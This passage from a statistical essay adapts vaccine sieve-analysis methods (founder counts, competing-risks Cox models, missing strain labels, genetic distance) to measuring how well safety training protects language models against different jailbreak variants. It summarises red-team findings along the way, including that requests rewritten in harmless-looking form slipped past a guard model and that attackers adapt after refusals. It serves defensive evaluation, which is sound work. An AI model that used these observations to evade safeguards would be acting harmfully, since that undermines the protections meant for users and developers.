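| Low doses: animals infected with resistant virus | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High dose: animals infected | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| High dose: average number of founder viruses | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Both vaccines protected well against low doses, which left too few infections to judge protection against the resistant variants. The high dose produced enough founder viruses for a comparison. Both vaccines reduced the number of sensitive founders, but only the one with the boost significantly reduced the number of resistant ones. The vaccine with the boost therefore looks like the broad intervention in the first section's example, and the one without it looks like the narrow intervention. The evidence for broad protection is weak, with ten animals per group and a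 p-value of 0.050.

Counting founders also revealed protection that was barely visible in the infection counts. At the high dose, the vaccine without the boost prevented only two of ten infections, which could easily be chance, but it cut the average number of founders by 60%. The same can happen in a jailbreak test when attacks succeed on almost every target within 100 attempts on both models, but the defended model gives far fewer harmful responses in total.

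If a defended model yields too few successes, the tester can copy the other part of the design and allow more attempts. Overall protection will then probably look weaker, as it did in the monkeys, where the boosted vaccine kept 83% of animals free of infection at low doses but 40% at the high dose. The tester should therefore report results for both numbers of attempts.

Follmann explains how to combine the number of challenges with the number of founders in *Incorporating Infecting Pathogen Counts In Vaccine Trials*. If a monkey escapes infection twice and then acquires four founders at the third challenge, its counts are 0, 0 and 4. In Follmann's example, ten placebo monkeys acquire 179 founders over 57 challenges, and ten vaccinated monkeys acquire 75 over 113. The averages are 3.14 and 0.66 founders per challenge, so the vaccine reduces the average by 79%.

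Counting founders helps more when they are common. Follmann assumes the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent rare events. When the average is 0.25 founders, an estimate of the infection probability that ignores the counts has 1.1 times the variance of one that uses them. When the average is 3, it has 5.8 times the variance. Testers would therefore gain most from counting successful attacks on weakly defended models.

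Founder counts can also show what kind of protection a vaccine gives. In *The mechanistic analysis of founder virus data in challenge models*, Ortega-Villa, Nason and Follmann (2021) used these counts and the number of challenges to distinguish no protection, leaky protection, all-or-nothing protection and a combination of the last two. A leaky vaccine lowers the risk at every exposure, so vaccinated animals tend to become infected later and with fewer founders. An all-or-nothing vaccine leaves some animals permanently uninfected, while the rest become infected as quickly and with as many founders as unvaccinated animals. Safety training could likewise make it somewhat harder to get an answer for every goal, or block some goals completely and leave the others unaffected.

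A vaccine can change the type of founder without changing the number. *Evidence for Env-V2 sieve effect in breakthrough SIV MAC251 infections* describes a low-dose experiment in which infections had an average of 1.7 founders, with no sign that the vaccine reduced that number. But in one segment of the virus's outer protein, viruses from vaccinated monkeys were less like the vaccine strain than viruses from control monkeys were. The researchers had focused on segments that the vaccinated monkeys' antibodies recognised, and found no difference over the whole protein.

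Newer experiments make founders easier to count. In *In vivo HSC gene therapy enables sustained eCD4-Ig expression for SIV prevention*, researchers used a virus stock with genetic barcodes and counted the different barcodes in each infected animal. A jailbreak log can give every attempt an identifier, including those that fail.

### Is an ordinary interaction test enough?

Such complete records lead to an objection to the whole project:

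1. Vaccine researchers usually learn which variant a person met only if that person becomes infected. Sieve methods exist to work around the missing exposures.
2. A jailbreak tester chooses the prompts and so knows the variant of every attempt, including the failures.
3. The tester can therefore calculate the success rate of each variant on each model directly.
4. An interaction test, a standard part of regression analysis, then checks these rates for a sieve effect.

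Sieve methods add nothing when the tester fixes the attacks in advance and logs them in full. The tester can tabulate successes and attempts by variant and model, then run an interaction test to see whether the intervention's efficacy differs between variants. The table also gives the efficacy against each variant, which infected-only methods cannot estimate.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, for example, tested two families of attacks against seven systems. The second family had about one thirtieth of the first's budget, and its success rate was lower by 0.46 to 0.68 against six of the systems. The exception was a guard model, a separate program that screens prompts. The first family built prompts from stock framing sentences, which the guard classified as jailbreaks, while the second rewrote the request in a form that the guard labelled harmless. The difference between the guard and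 the other six systems is clear from a table of success rates, and the smaller budget cannot explain it, because it applied to all seven.

In jailbreak testing, the interaction test should use a model that compares success rates by their ratio. If an intervention lowers one variant's success rate from 80% to 40% and another's from 20% to 10%, its efficacy is 50% against both, so there is no sieve effect. But logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds (successes divided by failures). The odds fall by 83% for the first variant and 56% for the second, so with enough attempts the test will detect an interaction. Vaccine researchers seldom have this problem because infections are rare, which makes odds almost the same as rates.

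The table also needs a proper control group. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) compares several models under many attacks. Two Llama models kept success below 30% across six attacks, but the jailbreaks that succeeded on them tended to get past content filters more often. This looks like a sieve effect, in which mostly the less detectable attacks get through. But the models differ in far more than their safety training, so we can't attribute the pattern to any one intervention.

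The objection fails when nobody records unsuccessful attempts. An incident database may contain only successful jailbreaks, and so may the reports from a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Follmann draws the same contrast between animal experiments, where researchers control exposure and see every failed infection, and human trials, where they see an exposure only if it leads to infection. With only the successes from before and after a safety update, an analyst can still calculate the case-only ratio.

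Sieve methods are also useful when a tester stops attacking each target at the first success and so doesn't learn whether the remaining variants would have worked. They also help when some targets have many more recorded successes than others.

### Attackers who react to refusals

Perényi and Stensrud show that the case-only ratio still holds if the vaccine changes how often people are exposed, as long as vaccinated and unvaccinated people encounter the variants in the same proportions.

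Attackers are likely to violate even this weaker condition. A vaccinated person never notices an exposure that the vaccine blocked, but an attacker sees the refusal and can try something else. Blinding cannot prevent this, because the attacker has to read the response to know whether the attack worked. A better-defended model refuses more often, so it will face more of the attacks that people try after a refusal.

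In this invented example, an intervention cuts the success rate of every attempt by 75%, whichever variant the attacker uses. Attackers try variant A on each of 1,000 goals and switch to variant C only if A fails. In one case, all goals are equally hard, and each attempt on the undefended model has a 40% chance of success. In the other case, each attempt on the undefended model has an 80% chance of success for half the goals and no chance for the other half.

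| Successes out of attempts | Undefended | Defended | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard goals, variant A | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Equally hard goals, variant C | 240 of 600 | 90 of 900 | 75% |
| Easy and impossible goals, variant A | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Easy and impossible goals, variant C | 80 of 600 | 80 of 900 | 33% |

If the goals are equally hard, an analyst who had only the successes would calculate a case-only ratio of (90 ÷ 100) ÷ (240 ÷ 400), or 1.5, which suggests a sieve effect that does not exist. With the complete log, the analyst can divide by the number of attempts, which gives an efficacy of 75% against both variants.

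Even the complete log is misleading when some goals are easy and others are impossible. On the undefended model, variant A succeeds on most of the easy goals, so only 100 of the 600 goals left for variant C are easy. On the defended model, 400 of the 900 goals left are easy. Variant C is therefore tried on an easier set of goals on the defended model, which makes the intervention look weak against it. An ordinary interaction test would also report a sieve effect here, so the objection in favour of such tests holds only if the attacks are fixed in advance as well as logged. The tester can prevent this error by trying both variants on every goal, whatever the result of the first.

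The number of attempts can cause a similar problem. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky vaccines protect highly exposed recipients at a lower rate*, shows that a vaccine that lowers the risk from each exposure gives less overall protection to people who are exposed more often. If an intervention cuts the success rate of each attempt from 40% to 10%, efficacy is 75% for one attempt but 34% for ten independent attempts. A variant that attackers try ten times per goal will therefore seem to get through the defence more easily than one they try once, even if the intervention reduces the success rate of each attempt equally for both.

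Automated attacks adapt too. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which a program builds using the model under test, from transfer attacks, which it builds using another model. A direct attack produces different prompts for the defended and undefended models, so the two models don't face the same exposures. Replaying the undefended model's prompts on the defended model would make the exposures equal, but it would probably exaggerate the intervention's efficacy, because the program chose those prompts for their success on the undefended model.

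One remedy would be to run the attack separately on each model, pool all the prompts and then test both models on the whole pool. Both models would then have the same exposures, including prompts that the program had adapted to the defence. This would not work well for attacks that take several turns, because each message depends on the model's last response. The pooled success rates would also not measure how well an attacker does when free to adapt, so the tester should report the unpooled rates too.

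Repeating a direct attack on the undefended model is also useful, because two runs can succeed on quite different goals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did this and measured how well the runs agreed on which goals the attack achieved, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.62 for one family of attacks and about 0.30 for the other. A difference between the defended and undefended models means little unless it exceeds the difference between repeated runs on the undefended model.

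#### The parallel with HVTN 505

Researchers faced a related difficulty in the HIV vaccine trial HVTN 505, where they could not tell whether the vaccine had blocked certain viruses or changed them after infection. *Sieve analysis of breakthrough HIV-1 sequences in HVTN 505 identifies vaccine pressure* (deCamp, Rolland and colleagues, 2017) analysed viruses from 27 vaccine and 20 placebo recipients to estimate how the vaccine's effect depended on the similarity between the infecting virus and the vaccine. Compared with the placebo group, vaccinated people had about a fifth of the risk of infection with the most similar viruses, about the same risk with viruses at an intermediate distance, and more than twice the risk with the most distant ones.

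If the vaccine blocked similar viruses, something else about it must also have raised the risk from distant ones. If it blocked nothing, the immune response it primed may have pushed the virus to evolve away from the vaccine strain. The samples were taken a median of 90 days after the last negative test. HIV changes very little in the first six weeks, but many of these infections could have been older than that.

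In jailbreaking, the prompt changes before the attack succeeds. A user may start with a familiar attack, get a refusal and rewrite the prompt five times before it works. If the report contains only the final prompt, the attack will look unfamiliar. So if reports after a safety update look less like the training examples than earlier reports did, the model may have become selectively resistant to familiar attacks. It may also have become equally resistant to all attacks, so that users have to rewrite their prompts more often before one succeeds.

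Researchers can distinguish between these explanations if they have a log of the whole conversation, including the first prompt and every revision. The HVTN 505 researchers had no such record, and neither does a company that receives only the successful prompt. Companies that run bug bounties could recover some of this information by also asking for the failed prompts.

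## Competing risks: the first success and its type

A tester who stops attacking a target at the first success records the number of attempts and the variant that succeeded. HIV trials produce the same kind of record because participants leave the analysis at their first infection. Researchers know the date and variant of that infection, but not which variants the person might have caught later. Statisticians call such variants competing risks, because a first infection with one rules out a first infection with another. Competing-risks models use the infection dates, which the case-only ratio ignores, and the number of people still uninfected on each date. This lets researchers estimate efficacy against each variant as well as the ratio between them.

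### The hazard of each variant

The cause-specific hazard of variant j is the rate at which people who are still uninfected at a given time become infected with variant j. Suppose 1,000 placebo recipients are uninfected at the start of a month, and 4 of them catch a matched virus that month while 2 catch a mismatched one. The hazards are 0.4% and 0.2% a month. The 1,000 excludes anyone infected earlier with either variant.

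The usual way to compare hazards between groups is the Cox model. For competing risks it has one equation per variant:

λ_j(t; z) = λ_0j(t) exp(β_j z)

Here z is 1 for vaccinated people and 0 for the placebo group. The term λ_0j(t) is the placebo group's hazard of variant j at time t, which may rise and fall in any pattern. Vaccination multiplies it by exp(β_j), so vaccine efficacy is

VE_j = 1 − exp(β_j)

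If β_j is −1.39, for example, exp(β_j) is 0.25 and VE_j is 75%. Peng, Juraska and colleagues used an extension of this model to analyse HVTN 705 in *Vaccine sieve analysis of deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression* (2025).

Researchers can estimate β_j without estimating the placebo hazard. For each infection with variant j, they list everyone who was still uninfected just before it and use the model to calculate the probability that, of the people on the list, this particular person was the one infected. For example, the list might have 900 vaccinated and 900 unvaccinated people. If VE_j were 75%, each vaccinated person would have a quarter of an unvaccinated person's risk, and the probability that the infected person was vaccinated would be 225 ÷ (225 + 900), or 20%. If VE_j were zero, it would be 50%. Multiplying the probabilities for all the infections with variant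 j gives the partial likelihood, and the estimate of β_j is the value that maximizes it. The amount of variant j in circulation cancels out because it multiplies the risk of everyone on the list by the same factor. A person who catches a different variant stays on the lists until that date and then drops off.

Each stratum, or subgroup, can also have its own list. Peng and colleagues used two lists, one for participants in South Africa and one for the rest. In a jailbreak test, each goal could be its own stratum. Each list would then hold at most two targets, the defended and undefended versions of the same goal, which keeps the advantage of pairing.

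### Testing for a sieve effect

In this model, a sieve effect between matched variants (j = 0) and mismatched ones (j = 1) means that β_1 differs from β_0. Lunn and McNeil published a convenient test of β_1 = β_0 in 1995. As *Applying the Cox proportional hazards regression model to competing risks* explains, it requires copying the data once for each type of event. Three invented participants would give six rows:

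| Person | Group | Days followed | Type of event | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placebo | 200 | Matched infection | Yes |
| 1 | Placebo | 200 | Mismatched infection | No |
| 2 | Vaccine | 310 | Matched infection | No |
| 2 | Vaccine | 310 | Mismatched infection | Yes |
| 3 | Vaccine | 700 | Matched infection | No |
| 3 | Vaccine | 700 | Mismatched infection | No |

The analyst fits one Cox model to all the rows and includes an interaction between vaccination and event type, whose coefficient is β_1 − β_0. If each type has its own placebo hazard, the estimates are the same as those from two separate models. A simpler version assumes that the ratio of the two placebo hazards is constant over time, which is unsafe when one variant is replacing another.

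The test statistic is the estimated difference divided by its standard error. In the worked example with 88 infections, the case-only ratio was 3.6 and the standard error of its logarithm was 0.48. The logarithm of 3.6 is 1.28, so the statistic is about 2.7 and the p-value about 0.008. A Cox model would give nearly the same result there, because few people became infected. Gilbert lists the Lunn–McNeil test for the hazard-based comparison in the RTS,S malaria trial, where the p-value was 0.06. *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing of Strain-Specific Vaccine Efficacy with Missing Strain Types* (Heng, Sun and Gilbert, 2022) extends the approach to more than two variants. One of its tests is for any difference between variants, and another is for efficacy that falls steadily from each variant to the next.

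### What the model assumes

The model assumes proportional hazards, meaning the vaccine lowers the hazard of a given variant by the same percentage throughout the trial. Heng and colleagues thought this reasonable for the main phase of the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which lasted under six months. The assumption looks doubtful for RTS,S. According to Gilbert, cumulative VE against matched parasites began at about 95% and fell to about 50% after a year, while VE against mismatched parasites fell from about 75% to about 33%. The hazard-based figures of 63% and 54% are therefore averages over a period when VE was falling. Waning can also look like a sieve effect, because protection is weaker when a variant arrives late in a trial than when it circulates from the start.

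Fay, Follmann and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators Used in Individual Randomized Field Trials*, show that when hazards are not proportional, the Cox model estimates a ratio of weighted average hazards. The weights are larger early in the trial and depend on the ratio itself, and they find this estimand hard to describe in plain terms. They warn that even with proportional hazards, a vaccine efficacy of 70% describes the population and does not mean that the vaccine lowers each person's hazard by 70%.

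If each attempt starts a new conversation, a language model's defences do not weaken with repeated attempts. The hazard ratio can still change as attempts accumulate, because easy goals drop out early, and at different rates on the two versions. Edlefsen shows that this happens with leaky vaccines whenever some people are at higher risk than others.

The other assumption is that censoring is uninformative. Censoring means that observation ends before any event, for instance because a participant moves away. It is uninformative if people who leave have the same risk as similar people who stay. In a jailbreak test, a limit of 100 attempts on every target meets this assumption. Giving up early on targets that seem hopeless breaks it, because the remaining targets are easier than average. If testers do this more often on the defended model, the defence will look weaker than it is.

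### Attempts instead of days

For jailbreaks, the attempt number takes the place of time in the model. Each attempt on a target that has not yet been jailbroken ends in no success, a success by variant A or a success by variant B. The hazard of A at the tenth attempt is the share of targets not jailbroken after nine attempts that A jailbreaks on the tenth. Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to jailbreak data.

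The Cox model treats time as continuous, but attempts come in whole numbers. This hardly matters when success is rare. But if a defence cuts the success rate of each attempt from 40% to 10%, the ratio of these rates gives an efficacy of 75%, while the continuous-time formula gives 79% (1 − ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.6). A regression designed for discrete attempts is better when success rates are this high.

A larger difference is that the tester, or an attack program, chooses the variant for each attempt. The hazard should then have only the attempts made with that variant in its denominator:

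Hazard of variant j = successes by j ÷ attempts made with j on targets that have not yet fallen

Suppose a program picks variant A or B with equal probability for each attempt. On the undefended model, a prompt of variant A succeeds 8% of the time and a prompt of variant B 2% of the time, so 4% of all attempts succeed with A and 1% succeed with B. Now suppose the program adapts to a defended model by choosing B nine times out of ten. The share of all attempts that succeed with B rises to 1.8%, and efficacy against B appears to be −80%, even though a prompt of variant B still succeeds 2% of the time. Dividing each variant's successes by the number of prompts of that variant corrects the error, but vaccine researchers can't do this because they don't see the exposures.

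The competing-risks model suits a test that stops at the first success. If the tester continues to 100 attempts regardless, a success by variant A at the fifth attempt doesn't prevent a success by variant B at the thirtieth, so the risks don't compete. The natural analysis is then a table of success rates by variant and model. An analyst who wants the time to the first success by each variant can still use the copied rows, but one target may now have an event in both copies. For such cases, *Competing Risks Analysis*, a post on the mailing list for the statistical software R, recommends a different variance estimate that allows for several events in the same subject.

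Stopping at the first success saves attempts but makes the estimated success rates less precise. With the success rates above, a test of 1,000 undefended goals would record about 199 successes by B if it stopped at each goal's first success, and about 1,000 successes by B if it made all 100 attempts on every goal. If attempts are independent, making all of them reduces the standard error of B's success rate from about 7% of its value to about 3%.

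### A defence that seems to make one variant more dangerous

In the test that stops at the first success, the undefended model resists all 100 attempts on 0.6% of goals (0.95¹⁰⁰). Variant A is four times as likely as B to succeed on a given attempt, so it succeeds first on four fifths of the goals where any attack succeeds. Variant B succeeds first on the remaining fifth, or 19.9% of all goals.

A developer then installs a defence that blocks A completely and doesn't affect B. The program chooses variants as before. Goals on which A used to succeed within a few attempts now stay in the test, so B has up to 100 attempts at each goal and succeeds on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, of them. An analyst who compares 19.9% with 63.4% will calculate an efficacy of −219% against B, and may conclude that the defence made the model three times as vulnerable to B.

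The table gives the expected results for this defence and for another that halves the success rate of both variants. All the numbers are invented.

| For 1,000 goals | Undefended | Defence removes A | Defence halves A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds first | 795 | 0 | 736 |
| B succeeds first | 199 | 634 | 184 |
| No success in 100 attempts | 6 | 366 | 80 |
| Attempts made | 19,882 | 63,397 | 36,819 |
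| Successes by B per attempt | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Efficacy against B, by share of goals | | −219% | 7% |
| Efficacy against B, by hazard | | 0% | 50% |

The share of goals on which B succeeds first within N attempts is the cumulative incidence of B. To calculate it, take the chance that a goal reaches each attempt without having fallen, multiply by B's hazard at that attempt, and add up the results:

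F_B(N) = Σ S(n − 1) λ_B(n), for n = 1 to N

S(n − 1) is the probability of no success in the first n − 1 attempts. It depends on the hazards of both variants, so a change in A's hazard alone can triple the cumulative incidence of B.

Hazards show whether the model has become more resistant to B. Cumulative incidence shows how many goals attackers will achieve with B if they use this mix of variants and stop when they succeed. A team that handles incidents should expect and plan for three times as many involving B after the defence removes A. The defence is still worthwhile, because the share of goals achieved with either variant drops from 99.4% to 63.4%. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials*, which discusses recovery and death as competing outcomes, says that a complete picture generally requires the hazards and the cumulative probabilities of every type of event, and this advice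 also suits jailbreak tests.

A tester can also check directly whether B has changed by running a test without A. If the tester sent B prompts as often as before, B would succeed on 63.4% of goals on both models. Vaccine researchers can't do this, because they can't remove a strain from the places where their participants live.

The comparison between variants is more reliable than the estimate of efficacy against each one. Suppose that a defence halves A's success rate per attempt and does not change B's. A then succeeds first on 635 of 1,000 goals and B on 317, and cumulative incidence gives efficacies of 20% and −60%, when the true reductions are 50% and zero. But the case-only ratio is (317 ÷ 635) ÷ (199 ÷ 795), or 2.0, which equals the ratio of the remaining per-attempt risks (1 ÷ 0.5). The two ratios agree as long as the hazards of A and B stay in the same proportion from one attempt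 to the next. An analyst who has only first successes can therefore detect the sieve effect correctly and still be badly wrong about the defence's efficacy against B.

#### Why vaccine trials seldom run into this

When events are rare, few people have dropped out by the end of the trial and the measures nearly agree. Fay and colleagues give a formula for converting one into the other. If F₀ is the share of the control group with an event and θ is the ratio of the two groups' shares, then:

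Ratio of cumulative hazards = ln(1 − θF₀) ÷ ln(1 − F₀)

Under this formula, the two measures of efficacy differ more when attacks succeed more often. A defence that lowers ASR@N from 5% to 1.5% has an efficacy of 70% by share of goals and 70.5% by hazard. One that lowers it from 80% to 24% also has an efficacy of 70% by share of goals, but 83% by hazard.

For this reason, an analysis that suits a vaccine trial can mislead in a jailbreak test. *Initial analysis of viral dynamics and circulating viral variants during the mRNA-1273 Phase 3 COVE trial*, a study of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, estimated efficacy against each variant with the Fine–Gray model. That model still counts people as at risk of one variant after they have had another, so its estimates reflect cumulative incidence. In a dataset that Heng and colleagues built to resemble the trial, only 5.4% of placebo recipients had the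 disease, and at that rate the choice of model would make little difference. For the defence that removes A, the same model would give a strongly negative estimate of efficacy against B.

Testers should choose the measure before they see the results, as Fay and colleagues recommend for vaccine trials. Otherwise, a developer could describe the defence that halves both variants as either 50% or 7% effective.

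### Ratios, differences and the world outside the test

Perényi and Stensrud question what efficacy against a variant means outside the trial that measured it. Trial participants are usually too few and too scattered to infect one another. In a mass vaccination campaign, vaccinated people protect their neighbours by not infecting them, so one person's vaccination changes another's exposure. Statisticians call this interference, and because of it, the infection risks measured in the trial will differ from those after the vaccine's release.

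One solution is to define the vaccine's effect among people exposed to the pathogen, or under an exposure that researchers control. Once someone is exposed, other people's vaccinations no longer affect the outcome of that exposure. *Quantification of vaccine waning as a challenge effect* (2024) makes the same argument for experiments that fix everyone's exposure.

This also gives Perényi and Stensrud a reason to report ratios. Suppose a vaccine lowers the chance of infection per exposure to a variant from 20% to 5%. If 10% of people are exposed, the risks are 2% without the vaccine and 0.5% with it. If 1% are exposed, the risks are 0.2% and 0.05%. The ratio is 0.25 both times, but the difference falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15. Researchers who don't know how many people were exposed can therefore work out the ratio of the chances of infection per exposure, but not the difference.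 Perényi and Stensrud acknowledge that differences are arguably more useful for many practical decisions.

Perényi and Stensrud illustrate their methods with an artificial dataset that imitates the RV144 HIV trial. Vaccination's relative risk for viruses matched at position 169 was 0.423 times its relative risk for mismatched ones. A simple comparison of infection counts and a pair of Cox models both gave this figure, and a third method gave 0.427. Such close agreement is expected with so few infections. The confidence intervals agree much less. The interval for the simple comparison runs from 0.169 to 1.061, which includes 1, the value for no sieve effect. The interval for the Cox models, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, runs from 0.000 to 0.696, and its lower limit of zero reflects how few mismatched infections there were. Perényi and Stensrud conclude that the vaccine's effect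 differed between variants, but this depends on which interval one trusts.

A jailbreak test records the exposures, so a tester can calculate differences as easily as ratios. Ratios are still the better guide to deployment, because attackers there will use a different mix of variants. Attackers also share prompts that work, so if a defence blocks variant A, more of them may learn about variant B, much as one person's vaccination affects another's exposure. That would change the number of successful attacks without changing the chance that a given B prompt succeeds.

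A developer deciding what to fix next needs the absolute differences in success rate as well as the relative reductions. Cutting a variant's success rate from 40% to 20% and cutting it from 0.4% to 0.2% are both 50% reductions, but the first prevents 200 successes per 1,000 prompts and the second prevents 2. To forecast how many successes an intervention will prevent, the developer also has to estimate how often attackers will use each variant.

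One of Perényi and Stensrud's assumptions transfers poorly to jailbreaks. To use data on first infections without measuring everything that affects people's susceptibility, they assume that susceptibilities to the two variants are proportional, so someone who is twice as likely as average to catch one variant when exposed to it is also twice as likely to catch the other. For jailbreaks, a goal that is twice as easy as average to reach by role-play would also have to be twice as easy as average to reach by encoding. As a partial check, they suggest comparing subgroups to see whether the ratio of their risks is the same for both variants. A tester could do this with categories of harmful request, such as violent crime and privacy violations. A tester who tries both variants on every goal usually doesn't need the assumption.

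### Successes with no variant label

In many trials, the variant is unknown for some infections. In the published version of the method for missing strain types, Heng, Sun and colleagues (2025) analysed the real data from the Moderna trial. The genotype was missing for 53% of vaccinated cases and 25% of placebo cases, according to a lay abstract on Statistics Views. Vaccinated people tended to have less virus, and swabs with less virus were harder to sequence.

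Dropping the unlabelled cases would make the vaccine look better than it was. If labels were missing at those rates regardless of variant, a true VE of 90% would appear as about 94%, because the analysis would keep 47% of the vaccinated cases but 75% of the placebo cases (1 − 0.10 × 0.47 ÷ 0.75).

Heng, Sun and Gilbert measured the bias in simulations for their 2022 version. True VE was 60% against one variant and 30% against the other, and about 45% of labels were missing in the vaccine group and 20% in the placebo group. Analysing only the labelled cases gave estimates of roughly 69% and 46%. The ratio of the remaining risks was still close to the true 1.75, because the missing labels had lowered both risks by about the same factor. When a recorded characteristic of the infection was strongly related both to the variant and to the chance of a missing label, the ratio fell to about 1.62.

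Giving more weight to the labelled cases corrects for the missing labels. If only half of the infections with a given viral load have a known variant, each labelled infection in that group counts twice. A refined version also predicts the variant of each unlabelled case from other information. It gives a consistent estimate if either the model for missing labels or the model for the variants is correct. In the simulations, both versions came within half a percentage point of the true VE on average.

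Weighting fails for swabs with too little virus to sequence, because no labelled case can represent them. The 2022 version treats these infections as a separate type of event. Bug-bounty reports that omit the prompt could be treated the same way. The efficacy against variants A and B would then apply only to successes whose prompt is available.

In the real trial, estimated VE was 94% against variants close to the vaccine strain and 84% against those with more than seven mutations. Vaccinated people therefore kept an estimated 6% of their original risk from the close variants and 16% from the distant ones, about 2.7 times as much. Protection against the distant variants was still high. The lay abstract describes a 62% reduction in protection, but that figure compares the two remaining risks.

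All these corrections assume that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether a label is missing does not depend on the variant. This may be reasonable for a swab, but it is much less reasonable for a jailbreak, because unfamiliar attacks are harder to classify.

Suppose the undefended model has 150 successes by familiar attacks and 50 by unfamiliar ones, and the defended model has 50 and 40. The true case-only ratio is (40 ÷ 50) ÷ (50 ÷ 150), or 2.4. If analysts fail to classify half of the unfamiliar attacks on each model, the ratio is still 2.4, because both models lose the same proportion. But the unfamiliar attacks that beat the defence may be stranger than those that beat the undefended model. If analysts fail to classify three quarters of them, and still half of those on the undefended model, the ratio falls to 1.2 and most of the apparent sieve effect disappears.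 Weighting can't correct this, because the labelled cases don't show what is missing. The tester could instead have experts examine a random sample of the unclassified successes from each model and use the results to estimate how many of the rest were unfamiliar attacks.

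## Distance between an attack and the attacks used in training

The marks so far have been categories, such as matched and mismatched. But a mismatched virus may differ from the vaccine strain at one position or at fifty, and an unfamiliar jailbreak may be a light rewording of a training example or something quite new. Vaccine researchers handle such differences of degree by using a distance as the mark. If v is the distance between the infecting pathogen and the vaccine strain, efficacy becomes a function of v:

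VE(v) = 1 − (rate of infection at distance v in the vaccine group ÷ rate of infection at distance v in the placebo group)

Without a sieve effect, a graph of VE(v) is a flat line. If the vaccine works best against close relatives of the vaccine strain, the line falls as v increases.

The simplest distance between two genetic sequences is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. If part of a protein is KLQAE in the vaccine strain and KLRAD in a virus, the two differ at the third and fifth positions, so the Hamming distance is 2. Some measures count a swap between chemically similar amino acids, such as E and D, as less than a full mismatch.

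### What a near/far split hides

Benkeser, Juraska and Gilbert (2020), in *Assessing trends in vaccine efficacy by pathogen genetic distance*, returned to the RTS,S malaria trial. They counted the mismatches in a stretch of 12 amino acids that immune cells probably recognise:

| Mismatches with the vaccine | RTS,S cases | Control cases | VE (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 91 | 46% (32% to 57%) |
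| 1 | 528 | 429 | 37% (31% to 43%) |
| 2 | 354 | 267 | 33% (25% to 41%) |
| 3 | 129 | 82 | 23% (4% to 39%) |
| 4 | 66 | 38 | 11% (−25% to 36%) |

Splitting the parasites into matched and mismatched groups would give vaccine efficacies of 46% and about 33%. The second figure mostly reflects parasites with one or two mismatches, because these caused most of the cases. It is a poor guide to efficacy against parasites with four mismatches, where the vaccine may not work at all.

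Benkeser and colleagues test for a trend across distances rather than comparing every pair, which would take ten tests, some based on few cases. At each distance v, they take the logarithm of the control group's risk divided by the vaccine group's risk, then fit a straight line, α + βv, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. A negative β means that efficacy falls with distance. Here β was −0.109 (95% confidence interval −0.183 to −0.036, p = 0.0036), so each extra mismatch raised the vaccine group's risk relative to the control group's by about 12%.

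They analysed five distances but present results only for this one. Multiplying the p-value by five, the simplest correction for five tests, gives 0.018, so the trend is still statistically significant. The method doesn't require the true relationship to be linear, but the slope can miss nonlinear patterns. For example, a vaccine that worked well against the nearest and farthest strains but badly against those in between could have a slope of zero.

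### Estimating a smooth curve

Some distances take so many values that almost every infection has its own. Sun, Gilbert and McKeague (2009), in *Proportional hazards models with continuous marks*, faced this problem with the first HIV vaccine efficacy trial, where the distance covered 581 positions of the virus's outer protein. They object to sorting such data into groups, because the results then depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Their mark-specific hazard model extends the competing-risks Cox model from a few variants to a continuous range:

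λ(t, v; z) = λ₀(t, v) exp(β(v) z)

As before, z is 1 for vaccinated people and 0 for the placebo group, and efficacy is VE(v) = 1 − exp(β(v)). The baseline λ₀(t, v) can take any shape, so some distances may be much more common than others, and their frequencies may change during the trial.

Too few infections occur at any single distance to estimate efficacy from them alone, so the model also uses infections at nearby distances. To estimate efficacy at v = 0.30 with a bandwidth of 0.10, it uses the infections at distances between 0.20 and 0.40. With the weighting that Sun and colleagues used in their simulations, an infection at 0.35 has three quarters the weight of one at 0.30, and an infection at 0.40 has zero weight. A wider bandwidth makes the estimate steadier but can smooth out a real drop in efficacy.

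They also show that overall efficacy can hide large differences between distances. Suppose the hazard at distance v, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 1 in the placebo group and 2v in the vaccine group. Efficacy at distance v is then 1 − 2v, which is 80% at 0.1, zero at 0.5 and −80% at 0.9, but overall efficacy is zero. In simulated trials of 500 people, an ordinary Cox model detected a vaccine effect about 6% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate. Tests for whether efficacy changes with distance detected a change at least 97% of the time.

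In simulations where efficacy fell from 70% at distance 0 to zero at distance 1, a test for any change in efficacy detected the decline 60% of the time with a bandwidth of 0.10. A one-sided test for a decline detected it 77% of the time, so researchers who expect a decline can gain considerable power by committing to that direction beforehand. Real trials rarely have this much power, because the simulated effect was extreme and more than two thirds of the simulated participants became infected.

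In a jailbreak test with a full log, the tester can estimate the same curve by comparing the two models' success rates at each distance. The tester needs the undefended model's results here too. Suppose attacks close to the training examples succeed 20% of the time on the undefended model, distant ones succeed 60% of the time, and training halves both rates. On the defended model, distant attacks still succeed three times as often as close ones (30% versus 10%), but efficacy is 50% at both distances.

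### The choice of positions

A distance over a whole protein can hide an effect at a few positions. In the RV144 HIV vaccine trial, Edlefsen and colleagues found no clear evidence that efficacy declined with distance, whether measured over the virus's outer protein or over four smaller sets of positions. Efficacy had been lower against viruses mismatched at position 169 but higher against those mismatched at position 181. Hamming distance adds one for a mismatch at either position, so the two effects would partly cancel. Their weighted distances ranked the viruses almost as Hamming distances did, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.95, so the exact formula mattered much less.

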